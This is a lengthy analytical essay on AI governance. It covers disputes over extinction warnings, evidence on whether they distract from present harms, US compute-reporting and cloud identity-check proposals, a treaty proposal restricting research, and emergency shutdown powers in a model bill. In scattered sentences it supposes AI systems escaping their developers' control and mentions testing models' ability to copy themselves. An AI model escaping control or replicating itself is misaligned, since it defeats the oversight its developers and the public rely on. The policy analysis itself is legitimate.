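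The speech gives weaker support than this summary suggests. Between the quotation and the praise, von der Leyen thanked the Parliament for its work on the AI Act and urged it to adopt the rules as soon as possible. She presented voluntary commitments as a step European companies could take before the Act came into force, so the extinction warning in her speech supported a binding law. The older policy documents show that officials added a risk to their list, but not that they removed any.

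The difference in signatories is more suggestive. The Future of Life Institute's list of the most prominent signatories to the pause letter includes Musk and the head of Stability AI, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Those three did sign the May statement, which did not require them to do anything. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, another AlgorithmWatch text, Müller and Spielkamp suggest why a company has so little to lose by warning of extinction. If AI stays under control, the company keeps its profits, and if it does not, nobody will care about profits. A rule on discrimination or workers' pay, by contrast, costs money this year. The argument explains why executives might welcome talk of extinction, but it does not apply to a real moratorium, which would cost them a great deal.

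*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, also argues that people who use technology to gather wealth and power are a greater danger than the technology itself, and that the regulations AI leaders were proposing would entrench those leaders' position. Whether a regulation would have that effect depends on its terms, and above all on how much it would cost a smaller rival to comply.

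Companies can also find it convenient to emphasize present harms. No leader of Meta had signed the extinction statement when it appeared, and Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, later argued that existing problems with AI deserved full attention. A speaker's interest in a claim also doesn't make it false. The tobacco companies were wrong because cigarettes damage lungs, and whether advanced AI is dangerous likewise depends on evidence about AI.

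### Blaming the machine

The ethics scholars' best point may be about responsibility, which experiments can do little to settle. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quotes, the "Stochastic Parrots" authors object to language that makes software sound like a being with its own purposes, and write that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

The extinction statement fits this complaint because it warns of a risk "from AI" and mentions no company, though the heads of three leading companies signed it. The pause letter fits only in part. Its signatories wrote of "powerful digital minds" that nobody can control, but also demanded liability rules and said "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

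*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, finds that institutions may overstate how independently a system acts and so obscure the human decisions around it. The review does not settle how much such language contributes to fears about future AI. Describing a system as out of control need not excuse anyone. Someone who keeps a tiger is usually liable for what it does because they chose to keep it, and a legislature could treat AI developers the same way.

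The point matters for emergency powers because a shutdown order stops a model from running but does not establish who was at fault or compensate anyone the model has already hurt. A government that acquired the power to switch off AI without doing anything about liability would address the fear expressed in the letter but not the ethics scholars' complaint.

### Testing the distraction claim on the public

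The claim about attention is the easiest of the three to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Three of the four groups of participants read five news headlines with a few lines of text, about either existential threats from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms and benefits, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

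People were more worried about present harms to begin with. In the June study, they rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but rated the impact of both as roughly equal. The table shows the change in ratings among people who read the existential headlines. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could produce a difference that large, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

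| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
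| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. The only evidence that they distracted people from present harms is a fall of 0.42 in the May study, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in June. The unadjusted P value for June implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as May's is unlikely among those participants. The comparison is inexact because half the May sample was British and the June participants rated every statement instead of one from each category.

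Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, a more cautious conclusion than their title suggests. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an online commentary, goes further and treats the distraction claim as untrue. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

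A rating scale also lets participants give high scores to both extinction and bias, but a legislative committee with ten hearings a year has to choose, and so does an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which forces a choice, but they base their published conclusion on the ratings. Five headlines are also little exposure, and by February 2024 the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. If that coverage had already changed people's priorities, the experiments could not detect it.

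Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, say that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when campaigns talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This makes it harder to believe that extinction has displaced the public's other concerns about AI, but legislators and donors may respond to different messages.

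### Laws, research money and the philosophers' reply

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to restate the distraction argument precisely enough to test in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, leads companies to frame discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. If it has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts from real harms.

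They doubt most of the causal links. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, reaching $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, usually by downplaying danger. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would take a risk by telling politicians that its product might end the world.

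On legislation, they point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk from the largest models and signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. Joe Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples refute the idea that politicians stopped thinking about the present, but they are only examples, and they are out of date because California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act have since put catastrophic risk into state law. Finding out whether such laws displaced others would require comparing the number of bills and hearings on present harms before and after 2023, and estimating how many there would have been otherwise.

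Defenders of the warnings have more trouble justifying the focus of international meetings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's 2023 summit emphasised existential risk, but reply that a global meeting naturally deals with global dangers, as a climate summit deals with warming before air pollution. Yet somebody has to decide which dangers count as global, and *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the priority given to extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries, while places such as Kenya have already experienced damaging online misinformation.

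The evidence on research money is also incomplete. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity where it will do the most measurable good. They add that one of the foundation's fellowship programmes placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that organisations working on AI ethics have continued to receive funding, and that public interest in the subject, judged by internet searches, has held steady or grown. Neither side can say whether the safety donors would otherwise have funded research on problems such as algorithmic bias or an unrelated cause such as malaria nets, in which case that research lost no money.

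Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing prejudice from training data might reduce present harm without reducing the risk of extinction, so a company with limited staff would have to choose which problem to work on. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, which is fair as far as the published evidence goes. But their reconstruction contains no premise about blaming machines instead of companies, so it leaves the argument in the "Stochastic Parrots" reply mostly unaddressed.

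### Lower safety standards in the name of security

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that framing AI as a matter of national survival lowers the safety standard it has to meet, above all in the military.

The critics start with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found formal risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate how likely a technology is to kill people, and that society should then decide, through democratic institutions, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit similar to the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers of safety-critical systems still work to numerical targets. At the strictest level of one common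 scale, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

No society has made such a decision about AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI laboratories and safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and have justified them by citing existential risk and a race with China. In the process, old terms have acquired looser meanings. A "safety case" was traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system was acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies now apply the term to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", for example, without quantifying the claim or defining catastrophe. An aviation regulator certifies a specific design against specific requirements, whereas a laboratory may test a general model on puzzles and treat the result as evidence about military uses.

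A defence official may see familiar words and wrongly assume that they refer to a familiar standard. Khlaaf and Myers West report that a US Defense Department task force on these models adopted the laboratories' style of evaluation, and that its work ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. The Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models had security weaknesses and were not recommended for operational use.

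The critics' objection to the vocabulary is persuasive, and it would hold even if extinction were a serious possibility. Their account of the cause is less persuasive, because it groups people who fear extinction with people who fear losing to China, and the two often want opposite things. The signatories of the pause letter called the race dangerous and asked for proof of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which is stricter than most engineering standards. The fear of losing to China, by contrast, gives officials a reason to accept an unreliable system now. Some AI executives have expressed both fears, which may be why critics often treat them as one.

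### Security as an argument against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In May 2025, for example, the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would lose to China without it, but it did not become law. OpenAI and Google used similar language about global competition when they advised the White House that year.

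Abiri argues that giving up regulation to move faster makes sense only if the lead it brings lasts, regulation slows companies down considerably, and the country is safer overall without the rules. Abiri disputes all three conditions. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. And deregulation removes protections against the dangers that worry security officials, such as disinformation, biological weapons and, eventually, systems that nobody can control.

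The point about protections is the strongest, because it does not depend on who is ahead. The evidence for the other two is thinner. A small gap on benchmarks is weak evidence of how well each country's military uses its models, and Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so its findings may not carry over to AI.

Abiri counts uncontrollable AI among the reasons to regulate and does not criticize extinction warnings. This position fits Sears's contrast between fear for humanity and fear of a rival. The moratorium bill would have blocked state laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and discrimination, along with those on catastrophic risk. A government could also accept both halves of the security argument, cutting ordinary rules to win the race while keeping emergency powers in case something goes wrong. It would then have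 few options between doing nothing and ordering a shutdown.

### Measures for both kinds of harm

The two camps share some proposals. The audits, watermarks and liability proposed in the pause letter would all address harms that exist now. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, in a letter whose title referred to "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". Its themes included licensing, which many open-source advocates oppose.

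There is also a theoretical case for joint measures. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that today's systems can make other catastrophes more likely without becoming superintelligent. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone. The pause letter cited the 2022 paper, but Dori-Hacohen criticised the letter, telling Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks".

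Each shared measure works better for some harms than for others. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent discrimination, fraud or a fatal accident, because victims can sue. It is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed the company's assets, or that would leave nobody to sue. Auditors can look for both bias and dangerous capabilities, but the tests differ, and an auditor who knows employment law may not know virology. Watermarks help people recognise synthetic media but would do little to stop a system that had escaped its developer's control.

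Müller and Spielkamp doubt that the cooperation can last. They agree that AI poses long-term risks but object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. If a policymaker multiplies even a one per cent chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs any present injustice, such as biased hiring, however strong the evidence for it. This objection applies to anyone who calculates that way, but it has less force against someone who fears a catastrophe within their own lifetime and can weigh it against other harms to people now alive.

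## Reporting of computing power and the fear of surveillance

The pause letter of March 2023 called on governments to track large pools of compute, and seven months later the United States began doing so. Compute appeals to regulators because it is physical, unlike a program, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which use too much electricity to hide easily. Critics worry that a government that starts by counting chips will go on to ask who is using them and for what.

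### From hackers to training runs

American officials first took an interest in rented computers because of hacking. In April 2015 Barack Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Donald Trump used that declaration on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to order identity checks on the foreign customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

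Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October 2023. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) contains two sets of reporting duties based on different laws. American AI developers and owners of large computing clusters had to report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing defence supplies. For cloud companies with foreign customers, Biden relied on IEEPA and the 2015 emergency. A presidential message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, presented the cloud duties as further steps against that emergency. An emergency declared over hacking had become a legal basis for monitoring AI training, the kind of drift that critics of the National Emergencies Act complain about. The Defense Production Act is a different case, because its powers also apply in peacetime.

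### A production law used to collect reports

The order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who owned a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, so a reportable cluster would have contained around 100,000 of them. At full speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days.

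Developers had to describe what they were training or planned to train, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of safety tests, including any on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

The Commerce Department collected the first answers through a compulsory survey in January 2024. Its draft permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) that September, would have required quarterly notices of plans for the next six months. Officials would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer. The questions could go beyond the listed topics to any "other information" about a model's safety or risks to national security. The draft no longer limited reporting to clusters in a single data centre, but it raised the minimum connection speed between machines from 100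 to 300 gigabits per second.

The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. Their answers would be confidential unless the president found that withholding them was contrary to the national defence. But "company" could include a university or any organised group, and the draft had no expiry date.

Critics objected mainly to the choice of law. At a budget hearing in June 2024, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte told the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that Congress meant the Defense Production Act for securing munitions in wartime, and that AI developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles", and listed AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones as the modern equivalents. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse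 of the DPA* (2024) argues that this doesn't answer the objection, because the Act exists to remedy shortages and the order did not increase the supply of AI. The foundation adds that if Commerce lacked the tools it wanted, only Congress could provide them.

The administration gave a fuller defence in the draft rule. It said that manufacturers of aircraft, sensors and security software already use AI, so the government has to know which models exist before it can judge whether the defence industry has what it needs. It argued that officials also need test results, because an unreliable model in a weapon could cause a fatal accident and an insecure one could let an enemy disable the weapon, and that they need to know what an adversary could do with these models. The Act allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

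Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, concedes that this clause is broad but replies that Congress tied it to the administration of the Act, whose purpose is to keep essential goods available, and that AI was hardly scarce. On this reading, Biden was gathering information for future regulation. Mehra also cites the order's concern with discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. This point is less convincing because the reporting section deals mostly with weapons, hacking and security.

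Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. If so, a president could obtain much of the same information by giving that reason for the order. The objection is a good reason for Congress to write a reporting law, but it does little to protect developers from having to report.

No court settled the matter. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed, and the draft rule lost its basis. This is a counterexample to the ratchet, at least for a power that a new president dislikes. But a notice published by govinfo renewed the 2015 emergency in March 2026, and Trump's own 2021 order on cloud customers still stands. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 executive order as expanding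 voluntary oversight of advanced models without requiring a licence.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A know-your-customer rule makes a company verify and record who its customers are, as banks have long had to do. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed such a rule for providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing on which customers can run software they choose. *BIS Cloud KYC Rule Proposed*, from the trade newsletter WTTL, quotes the official in charge, Alan Estevez, as saying the aim was to stop foreign attackers from using "our own cloud infrastructure" against the country.

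Providers would have to ask every prospective customer for a name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to reach the account. They would verify identities only for foreign customers, including anyone who controlled a foreign business or owned at least a quarter of it. Commerce had dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers after public feedback.

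Most of these records would stay with the provider, and Commerce could inspect a written description of the provider's procedures. The government would automatically receive a customer's details only when a provider knew or had reason to know that a foreign customer was training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, supported the aim but thought these automatic reports were illegal. CDT's *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) base this objection on the Stored Communications Act, which requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before obtaining customer records from most cloud companies. The law's emergency exception covers only an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a national emergency that presidents have renewed every year since 2015 does not qualify. Salgado and Litt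 (2024) made the same argument a few days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*. Litt had been the top lawyer in the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, so the objection did not come only from people who distrust those agencies.

CDT also feared that the definition of a reportable model would cover nearly every large model, since most can help write code or misleading text. Biden's order reduced that risk by setting a default threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but Commerce could replace it. i2Coalition, a trade group of web hosts and cloud companies, complained in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that Commerce could do so by publishing new technical standards without consulting anyone.

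CDT argued that the proposal would also affect the privacy of Americans, though it was supposed to exempt them, because providers would have to check every customer to find out who was foreign. An American driving licence does not prove citizenship or permanent residence, so providers would ask for passports and probably keep copies in case of an audit. CDT worried most about journalists and dissidents. Providers would have to keep foreigners' records until two years after an account was closed or last used, and those records would attract hackers. CDT asked for prompt destruction of identity documents and a shorter retention period, and Commerce could have adopted either while keeping the checks. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) raises similar fears about customers' data and also warns of a threat to free speech.

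The trade group objected to the rule's scope, cost and usefulness. It argued that the definition could cover blogging platforms, so that everyone would in effect need "a license to use the Internet". Commerce had estimated that a check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey of banks in which a review took at least 31 days and cost at least $500. That comparison probably overstates the burden, because banks also look for money laundering, but 20 minutes seems too short for checking a foreign company with several owners.

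The coalition's best evidence is a September 2023 report by the president's telecommunications advisers, who concluded that identity checks would be unlikely to reduce foreign abuse of American infrastructure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the government to follow that report. ITIF, a technology think tank, also accepts the goal but calls the proposed measures ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). But the advisers were writing about cyberattacks, which a hacker can carry out from one server rented for an afternoon under a stolen name. When a customer rents thousands of chips for months, the provider has time to find out who they are and a commercial reason to do so, because the bill is very large.

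Commerce had not finalised the proposal as of March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed similar duties in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have applied to sellers of advanced chips as well as cloud companies, but only when they dealt with foreigners, and would have required privacy protections for customers' data. Passing it would have answered the complaint that Commerce was acting without Congress, but AGORA lists the bill as defunct.

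The US government has since returned to export law, which Commerce also used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. A rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Although the rule targets hardware, a data centre operator in Malaysia, for example, can hardly comply without knowing who its large customers are and whom they work for. The rule therefore encourages foreign operators to carry out identity checks that Commerce never completed in the United States.

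### What each level of monitoring reveals

Suppose a university research group rents 64 H100 chips from a cloud company for 30 days to train a model. Chips rarely run at full speed, so assuming 40 per cent of the maximum, each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Over 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the 64 chips perform about 7 × 10²² operations. At two dollars per chip per hour, the rental costs around $92,000.

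| What officials monitor | What the records contain | What they show about the group |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Buyer, seller, number and location of chips | Nothing, because the cloud company bought the chips |
| Cloud accounts | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Who is renting, who pays, and when and from where people log in |
| Workload size | Number of chips, hours of use, estimated operations | A month-long job of about 7 × 10²² operations |
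| Workload content | Code, training data, model weights, results | What the research is about and what it found |

A chip registry, such as the one proposed in a model bill called the Responsible Advanced AI Act, would work at the first level. The 2024 cloud proposal worked mainly at the second. Reports under the Defense Production Act started from workload size, but the follow-up questions extended to content, since officials asked what a model could do and how it had performed in tests.

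The group's research becomes visible only at the fourth level, but account records can reveal a lot at earlier levels. An account in the name of a virology laboratory suggests the subject of the research, and login addresses can show that a researcher has collaborators in Iran.

The level of surveillance also depends on how legislators write the threshold. A provider can tell from its billing records whether a customer has used 10²⁶ operations, but not whether the training data were biological, which determined whether Biden's lower threshold of 10²³ applied. The group in the example would cross that lower threshold if it extended its rental to 46 days and was training on protein sequences. Somebody would then have to disclose the content of the work or inspect it. Biden's order put the duty on the developer, so the cloud company did not have to look, but officials who doubted a developer's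 word would have had to inspect the data. Rules based on a model's purpose or abilities target danger better than rules based on size, but they are also more intrusive.

### The compute governance report's own warnings

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, is the best-known case for using compute to regulate AI. The researchers, from universities, non-profit groups and industry, argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because officials can detect it, measure it and deny access to it, and because a few companies dominate the supply chain. A government could use compute to see who is developing frontier AI, direct resources towards beneficial projects, or enforce a ban.

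According to an essay in New Humanist, the investor Peter Thiel called this a blueprint for totalitarianism that could lead to monitoring of every keystroke on every computer. Thiel invests in AI companies and has an interest in avoiding regulation. But the essay quotes Sastry, Heim and colleagues' own warning that controls on compute could erode civil liberties, strengthen the already powerful and "entrench authoritarian regimes".

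They recommend several limits. Governments should leave small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI out of the system, and should use methods that protect privacy. They should restrict compute in advance only where acting after the harm would be too late. They should review the thresholds regularly as technology changes, and give the people affected procedural safeguards against misuse of the controls.

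Thiel's charge is wrong about a system that keeps to these limits, because such a system would exclude home computers, and counting operations does not record keystrokes. But the limits are only advice, and the September 2024 draft rule followed just some of it. The rule set a high threshold that Commerce could revise, but gave developers no way to appeal an intrusive question. The essay in *New Humanist* imagines a future panic in which experts dismiss judicial review and expiry dates as luxuries because extinction cannot be appealed. Legislators who want the limits to survive such a panic would have to put them in the statute that creates the reporting duty.

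### Monitoring researchers and restricting publication

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that goes much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of Biden's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². They would also move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into a monitored facility. American rules would have required the university group to report only a longer run on biological data, but the treaty would clearly cover the group.

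The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, researchers could keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations, and a fixed limit on compute would become less and less effective. MIRI proposes enforcing the ban through national laws and several kinds of verification, including interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

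Monitoring researchers raises different problems from monitoring chips. A better training method may need only a small experiment or work on a whiteboard, so inspectors cannot find it by counting chips. They would have to learn what researchers are thinking about, by questioning them or their colleagues or by reading their messages. Forbidden research is also hard to separate from permitted research. A method that makes training cheaper could help a developer build a superintelligence, but it would also help a hospital with a small budget and reduce AI's electricity use.

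A ban on publishing such work would be a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts almost never allow one. In 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A bomb design is narrower and more plainly dangerous than a paper on efficient training, yet secrecy still failed within months. A president could not easily use emergency economic powers instead. The i2Coalition doubted that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the Commerce Department to regulate the transmission of information, even for cloud services.

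Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Their proposal to restrict research as well as computing hardware makes sense for anyone who thinks the next large advance in AI could kill everybody. Someone who thinks that outcome unlikely would be accepting the monitoring of scientists for a small reduction in risk. The agreement would also make it harder to find out who is right, because it would ban some of the research that could settle the question.

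### Few actors, private checks and cheaper training

Defenders of compute monitoring respond to the fear of surveillance mainly by arguing that very few organisations train models large enough to matter, and that inspectors can verify the size of a training run without seeing what is in it.

The first reply was true of the Defense Production Act reports, which were estimated to involve at most 15 companies, but not of the cloud proposal, which required information from every customer to find the few who mattered. The number of large models will not stay so low either. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. Large companies would still train most of them, and Commerce could raise the threshold to exempt smaller developers.

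Raising the threshold has a drawback, however. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. In about seven years, the university group could train an equally capable model in a month with its 64 chips. The estimate is based on language models built between 2012 and 2023, and the trend may slow. But if an ability is dangerous enough to report today, a threshold that stays fixed or rises will eventually miss models that have it, and one that falls fast enough to catch them will eventually apply to universities and small companies.

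Privacy-preserving verification could make a lower threshold more tolerable. In the simplest version, a cloud company multiplies chips by hours, using records it already has, and reports only totals above the threshold, without opening customers' files. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a stronger check, in which chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer keeps a record of the training run, and an inspector later tests whether that record accounts for the fingerprints. If the developer and the inspector both trust the computer that performs the test, the inspector does not need to take away any code or data.

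These methods protect the content of research but not the identity of the researcher. A customer could also split one large job among several accounts, and a provider could detect this only by working out which accounts belonged together, which would again require identity checks. Shavit's scheme also depends on governments knowing where the chips are. That is feasible when training requires a hundred thousand of them in a few enormous buildings. If 64 are enough, inspectors would have to track small clusters in thousands of universities and offices, and each of them would have to trust the equipment and the people running it.

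Legislators could tie the reporting duty to cost as well as compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million on the assumptions used for the university group. The law could require a new vote on the duty once that cost fell below, say, $10 million, before the threshold applied to organisations its drafters did not have in mind.

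## The Responsible Advanced AI Act and the charge of overreach

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, whose provisions included a registry of AI chips. The Center, a small Washington group that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risks from AI, later closed for lack of money. The bill had no congressional sponsor, but it was the fullest early attempt to write an emergency power over AI into law. Critics who had opposed the general idea could now object to specific clauses.

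Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, argued for such a power in the Center's announcement, *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Green-Lowe said that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk, so the government must be prepared to "intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency".

### What the president could order

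The bill would have created a federal agency led by an administrator appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through it section by section. At first, developers would have had no duties for systems trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations. Above that level, they would have had to register their training plans and test monthly for dangerous capabilities. Systems that were near the frontier or could pose a major security risk would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment.

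Section 16 added an emergency power to these permits. The president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related risk to national security, and only Congress could extend it. During that time the government could suspend permits, stop work on frontier AI, require safety precautions, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. A catch-all clause also allowed any other action, consistent with the rest of the Act, that the administrator "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk". Ignoring an emergency order would have been a felony, and Mowshowitz puts the prison terms for the bill's felonies at 10 to 25 years.

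These measures differ greatly in how many people they affect and how easily a later government could undo them. Suspending a permit stops one system, and officials can restore it the next day. A moratorium stops every developer, including those whose systems are working properly. Officials cannot reliably undo a seizure of weights. Yet the same declaration would have made all of these measures available, whether the president based it on evidence about one malfunctioning model or on a general fear about the technology.

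The time limit was stricter than the one in the National Emergencies Act, but far longer than the 30 days the Brennan Center proposed. Such a limit only works if the law also stops a president from declaring a new emergency on the same grounds when the first one ends.

### Chilson's attack and the Center's answer

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that campaigns for new technology, called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had seen in his policy career. Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* makes the attack at greater length. Much of the article concerns effective altruism's influence on the bill's backers, which has no bearing on whether the clauses are sound, but the rest makes specific claims about the bill's text.

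According to Chilson, the administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. Once the president had declared an emergency, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, post guards to remove people from buildings, and call on the FBI and federal marshals. Chilson also objects to the agency's power to compel testimony and conduct raids, even for "proactive" investigations, and to a rule that would criminalize selling or giving away even one covered chip without the right form. Agency employees could be prosecuted for deliberately refusing to carry out their duties, so an official who thought a shutdown unjustified might have had a personal reason to go along with it.

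Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the article deeply misleading and disputed three points. The most important is how long the administrator's own power lasts, which Green-Lowe says is two months without presidential approval. Neither side quotes the clause, and Mowshowitz's summary describes only the president's power. The bill might have let an administrator's order last up to six months, but only if the president approved it within two. In that case, Chilson would be wrong to say that the administrator alone could keep an order in force for six months.

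Both sides agree, however, that an appointed official could have shut down the industry before the president approved. Even two months is about four times as long as Somin and Braver would let a president act without Congress. There is a reason to let the agency act first, since its staff would be the first to understand a failed safety test. But a president can usually approve an order within hours, so a deadline for approval of two or three days would still have let the agency act quickly.

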